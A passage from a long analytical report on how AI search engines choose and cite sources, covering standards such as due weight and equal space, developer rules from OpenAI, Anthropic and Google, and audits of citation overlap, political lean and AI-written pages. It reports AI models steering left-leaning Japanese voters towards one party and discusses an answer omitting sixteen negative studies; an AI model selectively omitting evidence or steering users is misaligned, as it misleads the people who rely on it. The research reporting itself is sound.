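What holds for people on average may not hold for an individual, though, and a control panel lets each individual choose their own sources. C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) describes groups whose members have learned to distrust everyone outside. A member of such a group would choose sources sincerely and get a list that confirms what they already think. User choice also has a practical limit, because most people have no view on which journals publish good sleep research and ask the engine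 so that they don't have to find out.

### When the outsider is right

Critics of reliability ratings object less to the occasional bad page than to the advantage that ratings give established outlets. These outlets have the track record that earns a good rating, and the rating brings them readers and links, which make them look even more established. A newcomer with better evidence may never find an audience. In the Pennycook and Rand study, people distrusted sites they hadn't heard of. This was useful on average, because many of the unfamiliar sites were bad, but it would also hurt a good new outlet.

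Researchers disagree about how strongly search reinforces existing popularity. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity*, modelled people who find pages only through an engine that ranks by popularity, and found that new pages took far longer to catch on. *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues, 2006) looked at actual traffic and found that search spread visits more evenly than such models implied, because people search for many different things. Neither result comes from a system that cites only three pages and so has less room for new ones.

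The early guidance on Covid is probably the most damaging evidence against choosing sources by publisher ratings. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization stated on social media as a "fact" that the disease was not airborne. Almost any rating of health publishers would have put the WHO at or near the top. In July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton argued in *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19* that the virus could travel through the air indoors, and 239 scientists supported them. By the end of 2021 the WHO's own public guidance described airborne transmission, so someone who asked in the spring of 2020 whether to open a window needed sources that disagreed with the WHO.

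Wikipedia's policy explicitly excludes any view held by an extremely small minority, "regardless of whether it is true". This is defensible for an encyclopedia, which is meant to record what experts think and relies on them to correct their own mistakes, but it is harder to defend for an AI system that people consult about what to do today.

Still, the case doesn't justify citing every dissenter. Morawska and Milton were specialists who published in a mainstream medical journal and had physical evidence for their claim. An engine that rated the argument and the evidence, rather than institutional standing, could have cited them as a serious minority while leaving out the people who blamed mobile phone masts. Most outsiders who contradict a medical consensus are wrong, and citing them all would mislead far more readers than it helped. The better response to entrenchment is to judge documents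 individually where possible and to label credible minority views as such.

### Three questions

The standards lead to the same choice of sources for many everyday questions, but to different choices when someone asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, how the candidates in a close Senate race differ on health care, or whether assisted dying should be legal.

| Standard | MMR vaccine and autism | Senate race | Assisted dying |
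|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Pages that match the wording best, including campaign sites | The newest stories, mostly about whoever is in the news | Campaign groups and recent news |
| Publisher reliability | Leading journals and health agencies | National newspapers and news agencies | Official statistics, medical journals, major newspapers |
| Independence | Studies of different populations by different teams | One copy of each agency story, plus voting records and local reporting | Distinct arguments, even if one group makes several |
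| Due weight | Systematic reviews and the largest studies | More on the two leading candidates than on minor ones | Depends on whose opinion counts |
| Equal space | One large study and one believer in the link | The same amount for every candidate | As many sources for as against |
| Fair exposure | Rotation among equally good studies | Rotation among comparable outlets | Rotation among comparable advocates |
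| Reader's choice | The reader's trusted outlets, good or bad | The reader's usual news | The reader's own side, most likely |

On the vaccine, due weight gives by far the best list of sources. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found no increased risk of autism, and other large studies have found the same. Equal space would pair it with someone who believes the vaccine is linked to autism, an arrangement that misled the readers in Dixon and Clarke's study.

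Publisher reliability is a surprisingly poor standard for choosing sources on whether vaccines cause autism. The paper that started the scare, a 1998 report on twelve children by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, which did not retract it until 2010. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which most lists of health sources would rank near the top, changed its website to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim. The studies had not changed, so an engine would have reversed its answer only if it relied on the agency's name rather than the research.

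The case for equal space is strongest in the election example. Voters are choosing between the candidates, and an engine that gives one of them more room is influencing the result. Due weight would follow the volume of press coverage, which tends to favour incumbents, front-runners and candidates who have just said something outrageous. But even here equality needs limits. A ballot may include nine minor candidates with almost no support, and a voter asking about health care probably wants to read about only two or three candidates. And if the candidates disagree over a matter of fact, such as how many people a law insured, giving their claims equal space repeats the mistake of the vaccine answer. The engine should give the candidates equal room to state their positions, but choose sources on the law by the evidence.

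Assisted dying is harder because no amount of evidence settles it. Parts of the question are factual, such as who uses the law and why. Oregon has published yearly reports since its law took effect in the 1990s, and an engine should choose sources on these facts as carefully as for a medical question. The rest depends on how much weight to give to a dying person's wishes, the sanctity of life and the pressure that a legal option might put on vulnerable people.

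On whether assisted dying should be allowed, "in proportion to support" has no single meaning. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans thought doctors should be allowed to end the life of an incurably ill patient who asks for it, but the American Medical Association's ethical code opposes physician-assisted suicide. Which side gets more sources therefore depends on whether they are weighted by public opinion or by the profession's official position. Publisher ratings hardly help either, because a source's quality depends on what it is cited for. A bishop's letter is an excellent source on what the bishop believes, even though it is a poor one on death statistics. The most defensible list would cite the strongest statements of each major position, in roughly equal numbers.

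No one standard is right for all three questions, but the standards can be applied in a sensible order. The engine first uses relevance to choose which documents to consider. It then treats reports of the same evidence as one source, judges the remaining sources by their own quality, and uses the publisher's reputation only where it can't judge the document directly. It gives due weight to positions on matters of fact, and roughly equal space to serious positions on matters of value and to serious candidates. The difficult step is separating the factual parts of a question from the parts about values, because people who disagree about a policy often disagree about which parts are factual.

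### What developers' rules require

The companies that build these systems have published rules that bear on source selection. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" (OpenAI, 2025). Under the heading "No other objectives", it also bars the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal. Where a topic has several sides, the model should "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support", which amounts to due weight. Under separate guidance for moral questions, the model should generally give context and a range of perspectives without taking a stance.

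OpenAI has since revised the Spec, publishing a new edition on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the change as a reorganization around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with an older one and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the rule on steering probably remains in substance.

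The new edition also contains a passage similar to the test for harmful omissions. As quoted by Mowshowitz, it says the model should consider "how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences" or a chance to think again, without treating its prediction as the user's decision. An engine following this guidance would predict whether the sixteen negative magnesium studies would change the reader's mind.

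Mowshowitz found no change in the Spec's "red lines", a set of commitments about how OpenAI will use its models. One red line for OpenAI's own consumer products is that personalization should never override any principle above the lowest level of authority, such as objectivity or honesty. ChatGPT may remember that someone likes herbal remedies and adjust its tone, but the memory shouldn't bias the evidence it presents on magnesium.

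*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to have. It rules out intentionally creating false impressions through "technically true statements or selective framings", which is a good description of paltering. It calls for balanced information on contested questions, but not "false balance" where the evidence is clear. It also calls for scepticism about content from low-quality websites, which is a reliability standard.

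Google's published criteria mostly concern which pages can appear. To show up in an AI Overview, a page must be indexed and eligible for a snippet, but it needs no special markup. Google has said that it built AI Overviews to show only information that top web results support, and its ranking systems give extra weight to signs of expertise and trustworthiness on topics such as health and money. These criteria apply to each page separately. In *AI features and your website*, Google comes closest to a criterion for the whole set when it promises "a wider and more diverse set of helpful links". Those links could vary in publisher, format and country and still all favour the same conclusion.

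OpenAI and Anthropic have thus written mainly about how a model should frame an answer, and Google mainly about which documents qualify for one. Neither kind of rule covers all of source selection. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product". The Spec therefore applies when the model writes a query, drops a source or mentions a study only briefly. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI also barred the model from covertly pursuing goals that influence its "tool choices", and a web search is a tool. But the Spec does not cover the index, the retriever or the reranker, which discard most of the candidate pool before the model reads anything.

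Whether the magnesium answer breaks a rule depends on how the studies were left out. Suppose the model read all twenty studies and deliberately left out the sixteen that found no clear effect. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI counted this as lying by omission, which it defined as "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Now suppose the reranker placed those sixteen too low for the model to see. The reader gets the same answer, but the model has broken no rule because nobody withheld anything deliberately. Anthropic's wording has the same gap, because it covers only impressions that Claude creates intentionally.

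Developers who build on OpenAI's models can also switch the objectivity rule off. In one example in the 2025 edition, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI marks the one-sided reply as correct, while noting that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI has promised never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover other companies' apps, and people using those apps may not know that they run on OpenAI's models.

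Even where the rules apply, they leave hard choices open. OpenAI's formula combines "acceptance" with "evidential support", but the two conflicted in the spring of 2020 on whether Covid was airborne. The formula also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts on assisted dying. Critics writing in Lawfare argue that Anthropic's framing of its constitution overstates the document's legitimacy and plays down where the power over AI behaviour lies. The same criticism applies to source selection, because there too a company writes the standard, interprets it and decides whether to enforce it.

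The rules are still worth having because they give outsiders something definite to hold the companies to. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* names "asymmetric coverage" as a form of political bias. OpenAI also concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, released tests to measure how closely the models follow it.

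Worked examples could show how to apply the rules to sources, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. One example in the 2025 edition, in which a user asks for the population of Paraguay, is harder than it looks. OpenAI approves of a reply that searches the web and gives about 6.97 million in January 2025, citing Worldometer, a website that adapts United Nations data. It rejects a reply from memory that gives 6.11 million from the 2022 census, on the grounds that the figure is probably out of date. But a population doesn't normally grow by 14% in just over two years, so the two sources almost certainly disagree about how many people live in Paraguay. The approved reply mentions only one of them.

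## Which sources do AI search tools cite?

Outsiders can't check whether an index or reranker follows the company's published rules, but they can see the links at the end of an answer. Auditors therefore send the same questions to several systems, save the links and count them. The counts leave little doubt that AI search tools cite different websites from those on a page of Google results, and different ones from each other. Showing that they cite worse websites is much harder, because it requires a standard for judging them.

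### How far the links overlap with Google's

Huang and colleagues took 11,000 questions from a public collection of real Google searches, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. They sent the questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search switched on, to Perplexity's search service running Grok (a model from Elon Musk's AI company), and to Google, where they saved both the AI Overviews and the ordinary results. They then listed the 100 websites that each system cited most often and compared the lists with the Jaccard index:

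overlap = number of websites on both lists / number of websites on at least one list

AI Overviews scored 68% for overlap with Google's ordinary results, Perplexity 38% and GPT 25%. The index understates the overlap because it divides the number of shared websites by the total number of different websites on the two lists. GPT's 25% means that 40 of its 100 most-cited websites were also in Google's top 100.

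Lists like these pool thousands of questions, so two systems can both cite Wikipedia and Britannica often and still cite different websites on any one question. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) compared the websites cited in each AI Overview with the ordinary results for the same search. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States, and Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. On average, 29.8% of the websites cited in an overview were missing from the first page of ordinary results. Some may have been on the second page, which few people open.

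Only 31.5% of the cited websites were among the first five results. This is slightly at odds with Google's statement that top web results support what AI Overviews show, although if an overview cites eight websites, at most five of them can be among the first five results.

The overlap was smallest on shopping questions. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked AI engines 1,000 questions such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones" and compared the websites cited in each answer with those in Google's top ten results. The average Jaccard score was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15.2% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. On more than half of the questions, GPT-4o and Google had no website in common. Citing only a few websites also lowers the score. If Google's results come from ten different websites and an engine cites three of them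 and nothing else, it scores only 30%.

In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to Google, Bing and six AI engines: ChatGPT with GPT-5 Instant, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, Perplexity's Sonar, Microsoft's Copilot Search and Google's AI Mode. Many of the queries were built from terms trending in July and August 2025. Of all the websites returned, 37% came only from the AI engines and 38% came from both AI and traditional engines.

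The 37% probably exaggerates how unusual a typical AI answer is. Each website counts once, so a blog cited once counts as much as Wikipedia, and the pooled sources of six AI engines are compared with those of only two ordinary search engines. But the answers to individual queries also differed a lot, and no AI engine's average overlap with Google or Bing reached 40%.

Published overlap figures for AI Overviews alone range from under 20% to about 70%, mostly because the researchers measured different things. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) looked at medical questions. Grossman and colleagues compared Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini in an audit of 11,500 queries, which *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarizes.

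| Study | What it compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Websites in an overview that were also on Google's first page | 70.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | The 100 most-cited websites of AI Overviews and of Google's ordinary results (Jaccard index) | 68% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Google's top five results that the overview also cited | 44.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Websites in an overview that were also in Google's top five | 31.5% |
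| Grossman and colleagues | Sources retrieved by Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini (Jaccard index, on average) | Under 20% |

Nearly all of this work is in English. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared the AI overviews on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, with Google's overviews in Chinese and in English. It measured how similar the answers were separately from how much the displayed websites overlapped, and concluded that neither measure can replace the other. For example, two engines could give someone searching in Chinese much the same answer but send them to different publishers.

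The language of a question may affect which sources are cited less than one would expect. Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai tested Microsoft's Copilot in several languages before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. According to Yang's *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), Copilot heavily favoured English-language British and American sources in every language tested. This fits the more recent finding that ChatGPT often searches only in English when the question is in Chinese.

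### Encyclopedias, forums and how much the answers use them

Wikipedia was the most-cited website in every system that Huang and colleagues tested. It appeared in Google's ordinary results for 81% of the questions, in Perplexity's answers for 58%, in GPT's for 49% and in AI Overviews for 28%. The last figure is probably low partly because Google showed no overview for 42% of the questions.

Wikipedia was already prominent before AI search, but AI search can make it more so. GPT's answers have far fewer links than Google's results page, so a single Wikipedia link makes up a much larger share of what the reader sees. Encyclopedias and other reference sites received 27.3% of GPT's citations, compared with 11.0% of Google's ordinary links.

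GPT and Perplexity almost never cited social media and forums, which made up 0.1% and 0.0% of their citations. The share was 8.5% for AI Overviews and 13.4% for Google's ordinary results, where Reddit alone appeared for 42% of the questions. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap on 300 questions about consumer electronics. Social sites accounted for 34% of Google's links, 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude's, while independent media and review sites accounted for 41% of Google's, 57% of GPT-4o's and 65% of Claude's.

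But AI search tools don't always cite forums so rarely. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) typed 712 questions about politics, health and the environment into the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and Reddit was the fourth most-cited website. ChatGPT averaged 14.7 sources per answer in that audit, whereas Huang and colleagues got a median of three from GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's programming interface. Results from one version of a product may be a poor guide to another, and GPT-4o-mini is now several generations old.

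Leaving out forums helps readers with some questions but not others. Someone asking about a safe dose of magnesium is probably better off without Reddit. But forums may have the best evidence on whether a laptop's hinge breaks after a year, because reviewers rarely keep a laptop that long.

AI engines also tend to cite newer pages than Google does. For electronics, Chen and colleagues found that the median age of cited pages was 62 to 90 days for Claude, GPT-4o and Perplexity, and 130 days for Google. For cars, it was 148 to 217 days for the AI engines and 493 days for Google. The size of the gap is uncertain because many pages carry no date, including more than half of Google's pages about cars. Preferring new pages makes sense for phones, but for a question about magnesium and sleep, a careful trial from ten years ago may be better evidence than last month's blog post.

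AI search tools can cite a page but make little use of it. Huang and colleagues measured use by splitting a sample of answers into single facts and having a small language model estimate how likely each cited page was to support each fact. They compared each page with the average page in the same answer. In AI Overviews, forum and social media pages scored 22.1 percentage points below average, pages with a negative tone scored 13.8 points below, and Wikipedia scored 5.4 points above. Wikipedia's advantage was 2.6 points in GPT's answers and 9.6 in Perplexity's. Government pages scored 3.5 to 4.6 points below average in all three systems. Readers who see a Reddit link beneath an overview may therefore think that users' experiences informed the answer when they contributed very little.

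Pages of under 200 words appeared to score badly everywhere, but each page's score came from its single best-matching passage, and a long page has more passages that could match. When Huang and colleagues averaged over passages instead, the penalty for short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1 in the sample they rechecked. Forum pages are often short, so this may also explain part of their low score. The scores also don't measure whether a page deserved more space than it got.

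### Are the cited websites better or worse?

Google's first page is a convenient standard for comparison, but not a neutral one. Xu and colleagues found that, in searches that produced an AI Overview, 49.9% of first-page links went to platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and Reddit, compared with 14.2% of the overviews' citations. An engine that dropped most of those links would give very different results from Google's, but it might serve its readers better.

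Xu and colleagues also scored websites from 0 to 1 using the combined expert ratings that Lin, Lasser and colleagues published in 2023. Across the searches they could compare, the websites in AI Overviews averaged 0.728 and those on the whole first page averaged 0.618. The overviews scored about the same as the top five results, but lower than the top result alone (0.740 compared with 0.777). On average, AI Overviews therefore give slightly lower-rated sources to readers who would otherwise have clicked the first link, but higher-rated ones to readers who would have looked further down the page.

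Websites cited in an overview but missing from the first page had a slightly higher average rating than those on the first page, 0.757 against 0.724. In this sample, departing from Google's ranking was not a sign of poor quality. The ratings covered only 60.4% of the overviews' citations and 48.6% of the first-page links, so all these averages leave out many websites.

The sample is also a poor guide to medicine, because half of the searches were about sport and only 278 were about health. *Does the Citation Matter?* found the opposite tendency for medical questions, with AI Overviews citing commercial health publishers more often than Google's top five results did, and academic health systems and government health services less often. A commercial site can still explain a condition accurately and in plainer words, but the comparison gives some reason to doubt that AI Overviews are most selective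 where mistakes matter most.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI engines were no more credible than ordinary search engines. They took scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, and converted them to a scale from −10 to 10. Wikipedia scored −0.9 and made up nearly a third of all the rated links, so its score had a large effect on the results. Gemini came last, and 41% of its rated citations were to Wikipedia. Bing came first, partly because 28% of its rated links led to bing.com, which scored 6.3. Anyone who trusts Wikipedia more than bing.com could reasonably reverse this ranking.

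### Pages that AI probably wrote

Publisher ratings also don't show whether a person or an AI wrote a particular page. Allaham and Diakopoulos collected the text of 19,154 pages that the four engines had cited and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. Pangram classified 3,056 of the pages, about 16%, as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

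Allaham and Diakopoulos tested the detector Pangram before relying on it. It flagged none of the 200 texts that people had written before 2022, but it missed 31.4% of 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news. If it missed the same share of the AI-generated pages among those cited, the true figure would be about 23% rather than 16%.

That correction is rough. It assumes that AI wrote all 105 articles, which Allaham and Diakopoulos could not confirm, and Pangram missed none of the 200 AI texts that they generated themselves. False alarms probably explain little of the 16%. Pangram raised none in 200 human-written texts, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 1.5%, at least for the kinds of writing tested, which were research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. Pangram could do worse on marketing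 copy or government web pages.

AI-generated pages aren't necessarily wrong. A hospital might use a language model to draft an accurate leaflet and have a doctor check it, and some of the pages that Pangram flagged were in the US government's archive of medical papers. A more general worry is that several AI-generated pages may not be independent sources, because a model may have rewritten them all from the same article. Publisher ratings would be little help, since about two thirds of the websites with flagged pages had only one.

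The audit also lacks a comparison with ordinary search results for the same questions. If 16% of those pages were AI-generated too, the engines would be reflecting what is on the web, whereas a share of 5% would mean that their selection favours such pages. The differences between the four engines suggest that selection plays some part, because all four answered the same questions from the same web.

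### Political lean, and what users reward

The largest study of political lean, by Yang, uses answers from LMArena, the comparison site that Strauss and colleagues also used. It covers 366,087 citations made by 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google between March and May 2025. Only 32,865 (9%) were to news outlets, and the findings about politics are based on those.

Yang scored each outlet's politics using data on who shared its articles on Twitter, matched to American voter registration. An outlet shared only by Democrats would score −1, and one shared only by Republicans +1. Models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google all cited left-leaning outlets more than right-leaning ones. They rarely cited outlets with low quality ratings, and a small number of outlets received most of the citations. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most often, Perplexity's cited the BBC and Google's cited Indiatimes.

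It isn't obvious that an engine should aim for a score of zero on this scale. If the outlets with the best reputations for accuracy have mostly Democratic readers, an engine that selects only for accuracy will lean left. The score also depends on the questions, because people with different politics search in different words.

The lean looks less peculiar to AI when AI tools are compared with other search products. In Zhang and colleagues' study, all eight engines leaned left, including ordinary Google and Bing. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici and colleagues, 2025) used Google News as its baseline on 24 topics. Relative to Google News, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaned somewhat to the right, and Gemini 2.0 Flash modestly to the left. OpenAI's models can therefore count as left-leaning by one measure and right-leaning by another, although the two studies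 tested different models on different questions. Experiments that change only the publisher's name on an article can separate a preference for the publisher from a preference for the content, which citation counts can't do.

Yang also examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and users picked the one they preferred. After allowing for answer length and number of citations, Yang found no significant link between users' choices and either the political lean or the quality of the outlets cited.

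A small effect could have gone unnoticed in a sample of that size. Still, we would expect this result if people judge an answer by reading it and seldom open its sources. However, Zhang and colleagues, citing work by the creators of the same dataset, report that the number and type of citations strongly influence users even when the attributions are wrong.

A model trained on preference ratings like these may learn to add links, but it will get little or no reward for choosing better ones.

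### Five models and the 2026 Senate races

Miyazaki and Thompson traced how AI models select sources, from the first search to the final citation. They asked five models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the same simple question about each of the 35 US Senate races. The question was open enough that the models had to decide what a voter needs to know, such as how to vote, what the candidates stand for or who is ahead. The researchers asked it every day from 17 October to 3 November 2026, the last 18 days before the election, and recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five per model for each race each day.

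The models looked for different things from their first search onward. Grok looked for nearly everything, including the candidates, the main issues and voting instructions. Claude searched for polls far more often than for the candidates' positions, while GPT and Gemini did the reverse.

Their citations differed in a similar way. About a quarter of GPT's were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' campaign sites. Over half of Claude's were to news. Claude also cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never a campaign or government site. Miyazaki and Thompson compare GPT to a civic guide and Claude to a news desk.

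The models also differed in which news outlet they cited most: the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, more often than any website that averages polls. A price of 80% on Kalshi reflects how likely traders think a candidate is to win, so a voter who reads it as the candidate's share of the vote would be badly wrong.

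When two models answered the same question on the same day, most pairs shared less than 10% of their sources. Some of the difference is probably chance, since Jiang and colleagues found that even a single version of ChatGPT fetches many different pages when it answers the same question repeatedly. A fair test would compare the overlap between models with the overlap between two answers from the same model to the same question that day. If two of Claude's answers shared only 15% of their sources, a 10% overlap with GPT would be unremarkable.

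Chance is a much weaker explanation for why the tools cite different kinds of website. Over thousands of answers, random variation would not give GPT a quarter of its citations from government sites and Claude almost none.

It isn't obvious which model served voters better. GPT's users are more likely to get the candidates' own accounts and reliable instructions on voting, while Claude's users are more likely to get reporters' accounts and the state of the race. A voter might sensibly want both, because a campaign site is the best source on what a candidate promises but a poor one on whether the promise is realistic.

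A more serious fault would be to favour one candidate within a race, for example by citing the Democrat's campaign site and only news reports about the Republican. Totals for each kind of website can't reveal that, because GPT's campaign citations could be evenly split in every race or lopsided in each one. Nor do different sources guarantee different advice. In Japan's 2026 general election, five models all steered voters with left-leaning views towards the Communist Party, as Miyazaki and Hall (2026) found in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*

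### Checking against a known answer

Some election questions have a complete, official answer, which gives auditors a more reliable benchmark than Google's first page of results. States United's *AI and Elections* tested how well AI platforms answer voters' questions. ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 39.4% of its responses, and Google's AI did so in 55.6%. Of the 3,481 links in the main study, 12.3% went to Wikipedia.

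The state's own website is the authority on how and when to vote, so leaving it out of an answer to those questions is a clear fault. Citing Yahoo isn't clearly a fault, and citing a government site less often than a competing tool does would be much weaker evidence of one.

States United also asked who was running for particular offices. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for 88.9% of the questions about governors' races. Arizona's large and changing field caused most of the failures, so the figure shouldn't be read as a typical error rate. But it measures omission directly, which few audits do, because the auditors knew every name that belonged on the list and could see which were missing, even if every name ChatGPT gave was correct.

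Most questions have no official list. To check the magnesium answer in the same way, an auditor would need the candidate pool and the result of every study in it. The large audits record which websites the engines cited, and sometimes how credible or partisan those websites are, but not what each study found. An engine could therefore cite credible websites with no overall political lean, overlap heavily with Google, and still mislead people who ask about magnesium. Huang and colleagues suggest labelling the stance of each source in future audits of political questions, and the same method would work for medical ones.

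Another approach tests what people know after using these tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes a survey of 2,499 British adults around the time of the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one for information relevant to their vote, which is about 13% of all eligible voters.

The Institute then ran randomized trials with 2,858 people. Participants first rated their agreement with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. This held for all four topics, even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more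 persuasive.

That is fairly strong evidence that chatbots don't leave voters worse informed than search does, because it measures people's beliefs rather than links. It also suggests that many differences between source lists don't matter much for basic facts, since a correct immigration figure is the same on the BBC and on Wikipedia.

The Institute warns that it tested only a few models, in short sessions in one country, and that newer models may behave differently. The trials also compared chatbots with search engines, so they would show no difference between the two groups if both tools left out the same evidence. And people can judge a list of claims correctly while misunderstanding the research behind them, like the reader in the ten-study example who saw only negative results and thought the research was unanimous.

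## Why do AI systems favour some sources over others?

Counting links can show that GPT tends to cite government websites and Claude tends to cite news sites, but not why. An answer engine may cite a page because rival pages block its crawler, because the page closely matches the query, because the model favours the publisher, or because several other pages repeat the same claim. These causes overlap in live products, and a famous newspaper with an open website could benefit from all of them at once. To separate them, researchers have to change one and hold the rest constant, which usually requires an artificial test instead of the live web.

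### Which pages a system can reach

In the last week before Japan's general election of February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall asked five AI models which party invented voters should choose. Each voter had a gender, a region and an urban or rural home, and most also had an opinion on one of twelve issues, such as nuclear power or the pacifist constitution. The researchers told the models to search the web and pick one of eleven parties. Covering every combination of traits took 1,100 prompts per model per day, and 36,300 over the whole study. The models were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which also searched the social network X.

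When the voter gave no opinion, four of the five models recommended the Communist Party in under 2% of answers, and GPT-5 Mini did so in 7%. The models recommended it much more often when the voter gave a left-leaning opinion. If the voter wanted to keep the constitution as it is, for example, the party's share rose by 37 percentage points for Gemini and by 98 for the version of Grok that searched X. The voter's gender changed recommendations by a few points at most.

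Matching voters to the nearest party doesn't explain this, because the Communists held none of these left-leaning positions alone. The Social Democrats nearly always agreed with them, and a third left-wing party, Reiwa Shinsengumi, often did. The Communists answered "neither" when a newspaper asked whether they favoured closer ties with China, while the Social Democrats were in favour. Yet GPT-5 Mini and Gemini were far more likely to pick the Communist Party for a voter who wanted cooperation with China (up 60 and 42 points respectively).

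Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sites the models could read. The Communist Party's website, which includes its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata* (Red Flag), is fully open, while major Japanese news outlets block AI crawlers. The party's site was among the five most-cited sites for every model except Gemini, which almost never printed its links. In 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, party websites were the most common kind of source, and most of those links were to the Communist Party's site.

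A separate test used 30 web addresses to measure whether the models could tell party publicity from journalism. The addresses included newspapers, broadcasters, party news pages and decoys such as a pop group's site. Four models labelled each address as news or public relations 100 times, with and without web search. They nearly always labelled the newspapers and broadcasters correctly, but some models labelled certain party pages as news almost every time. Web search did not reliably improve the results.

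"News" is a defensible label for *Akahata* itself. Miyazaki and Hall point out that it has a masthead, signed editorials and ordinary news stories. But a voter would need to know that it is a newspaper that belongs to a party, and a choice between "news" and "public relations" can't express that.

The experiment gives strong evidence that a voter's opinions change the recommendation, because the prompts varied those opinions systematically. It gives much weaker evidence that access explains the choice of party, because it didn't vary which websites the AI systems could reach. Grok's results also count against the access explanation. Both versions drew mainly on national newspapers, so the newspapers must have been accessible, yet Grok showed the largest shift towards the Communists on the constitution.

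A month after the election, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the test with web search switched off. Left-leaning opinions still pushed all four models they retested towards the Communist Party. The effect was at least as strong as before in GPT-4o Mini and Grok, but much weaker in Gemini and GPT-5 Mini. Among newer models, a left-leaning opinion raised the party's share by 56 points with search and 60 without for GPT-5.4, and by 43 with search and 42 without for Claude Opus 4.6. The newer models answered only 100 prompts in each condition, so small differences between these figures mean little.

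Access to sources during a search therefore can't be the main reason for GPT-5.4's or Claude's recommendations. These models probably learned in training to associate such opinions with the Communists. An open archive could also have contributed to that by supplying more of the training text, but the study doesn't test this. Access during search remains a plausible partial cause of GPT-5 Mini's recommendations, because that model relied most on party sites and changed its answers most when it couldn't search. A better test would give a model the same search results with and without the Communist Party's pages and compare its recommendations.

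The part of the web that AI companies may freely read could be less reliable than the web as a whole, because reputable news sites are more likely to block AI crawlers. Websites use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they don't want. Among sites with such a file, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The reputable sites had been adding restrictions quickly since 2023, while the misinformation sites had hardly changed theirs.

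Blocking crawlers probably affects which good outlets appear in answers more than whether bad ones do, at least in English. A site can block a crawler that collects training text and still admit one that serves a search engine, and some publishers that block crawlers sell access through licensing deals. The audit of LMArena answers found that AI search tools rarely cited news outlets with low quality ratings.

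### How well a page matches the query

Among the pages a system can reach, relevance has a large effect on which ones it favours. Early evidence comes from *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), in which Wan, Wallace and Klein collected real web passages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. In each test, they gave a model one passage that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", without their web addresses, and told it to answer from the text alone. A passage's win rate was the share of its tests in which the model's answer agreed with it.

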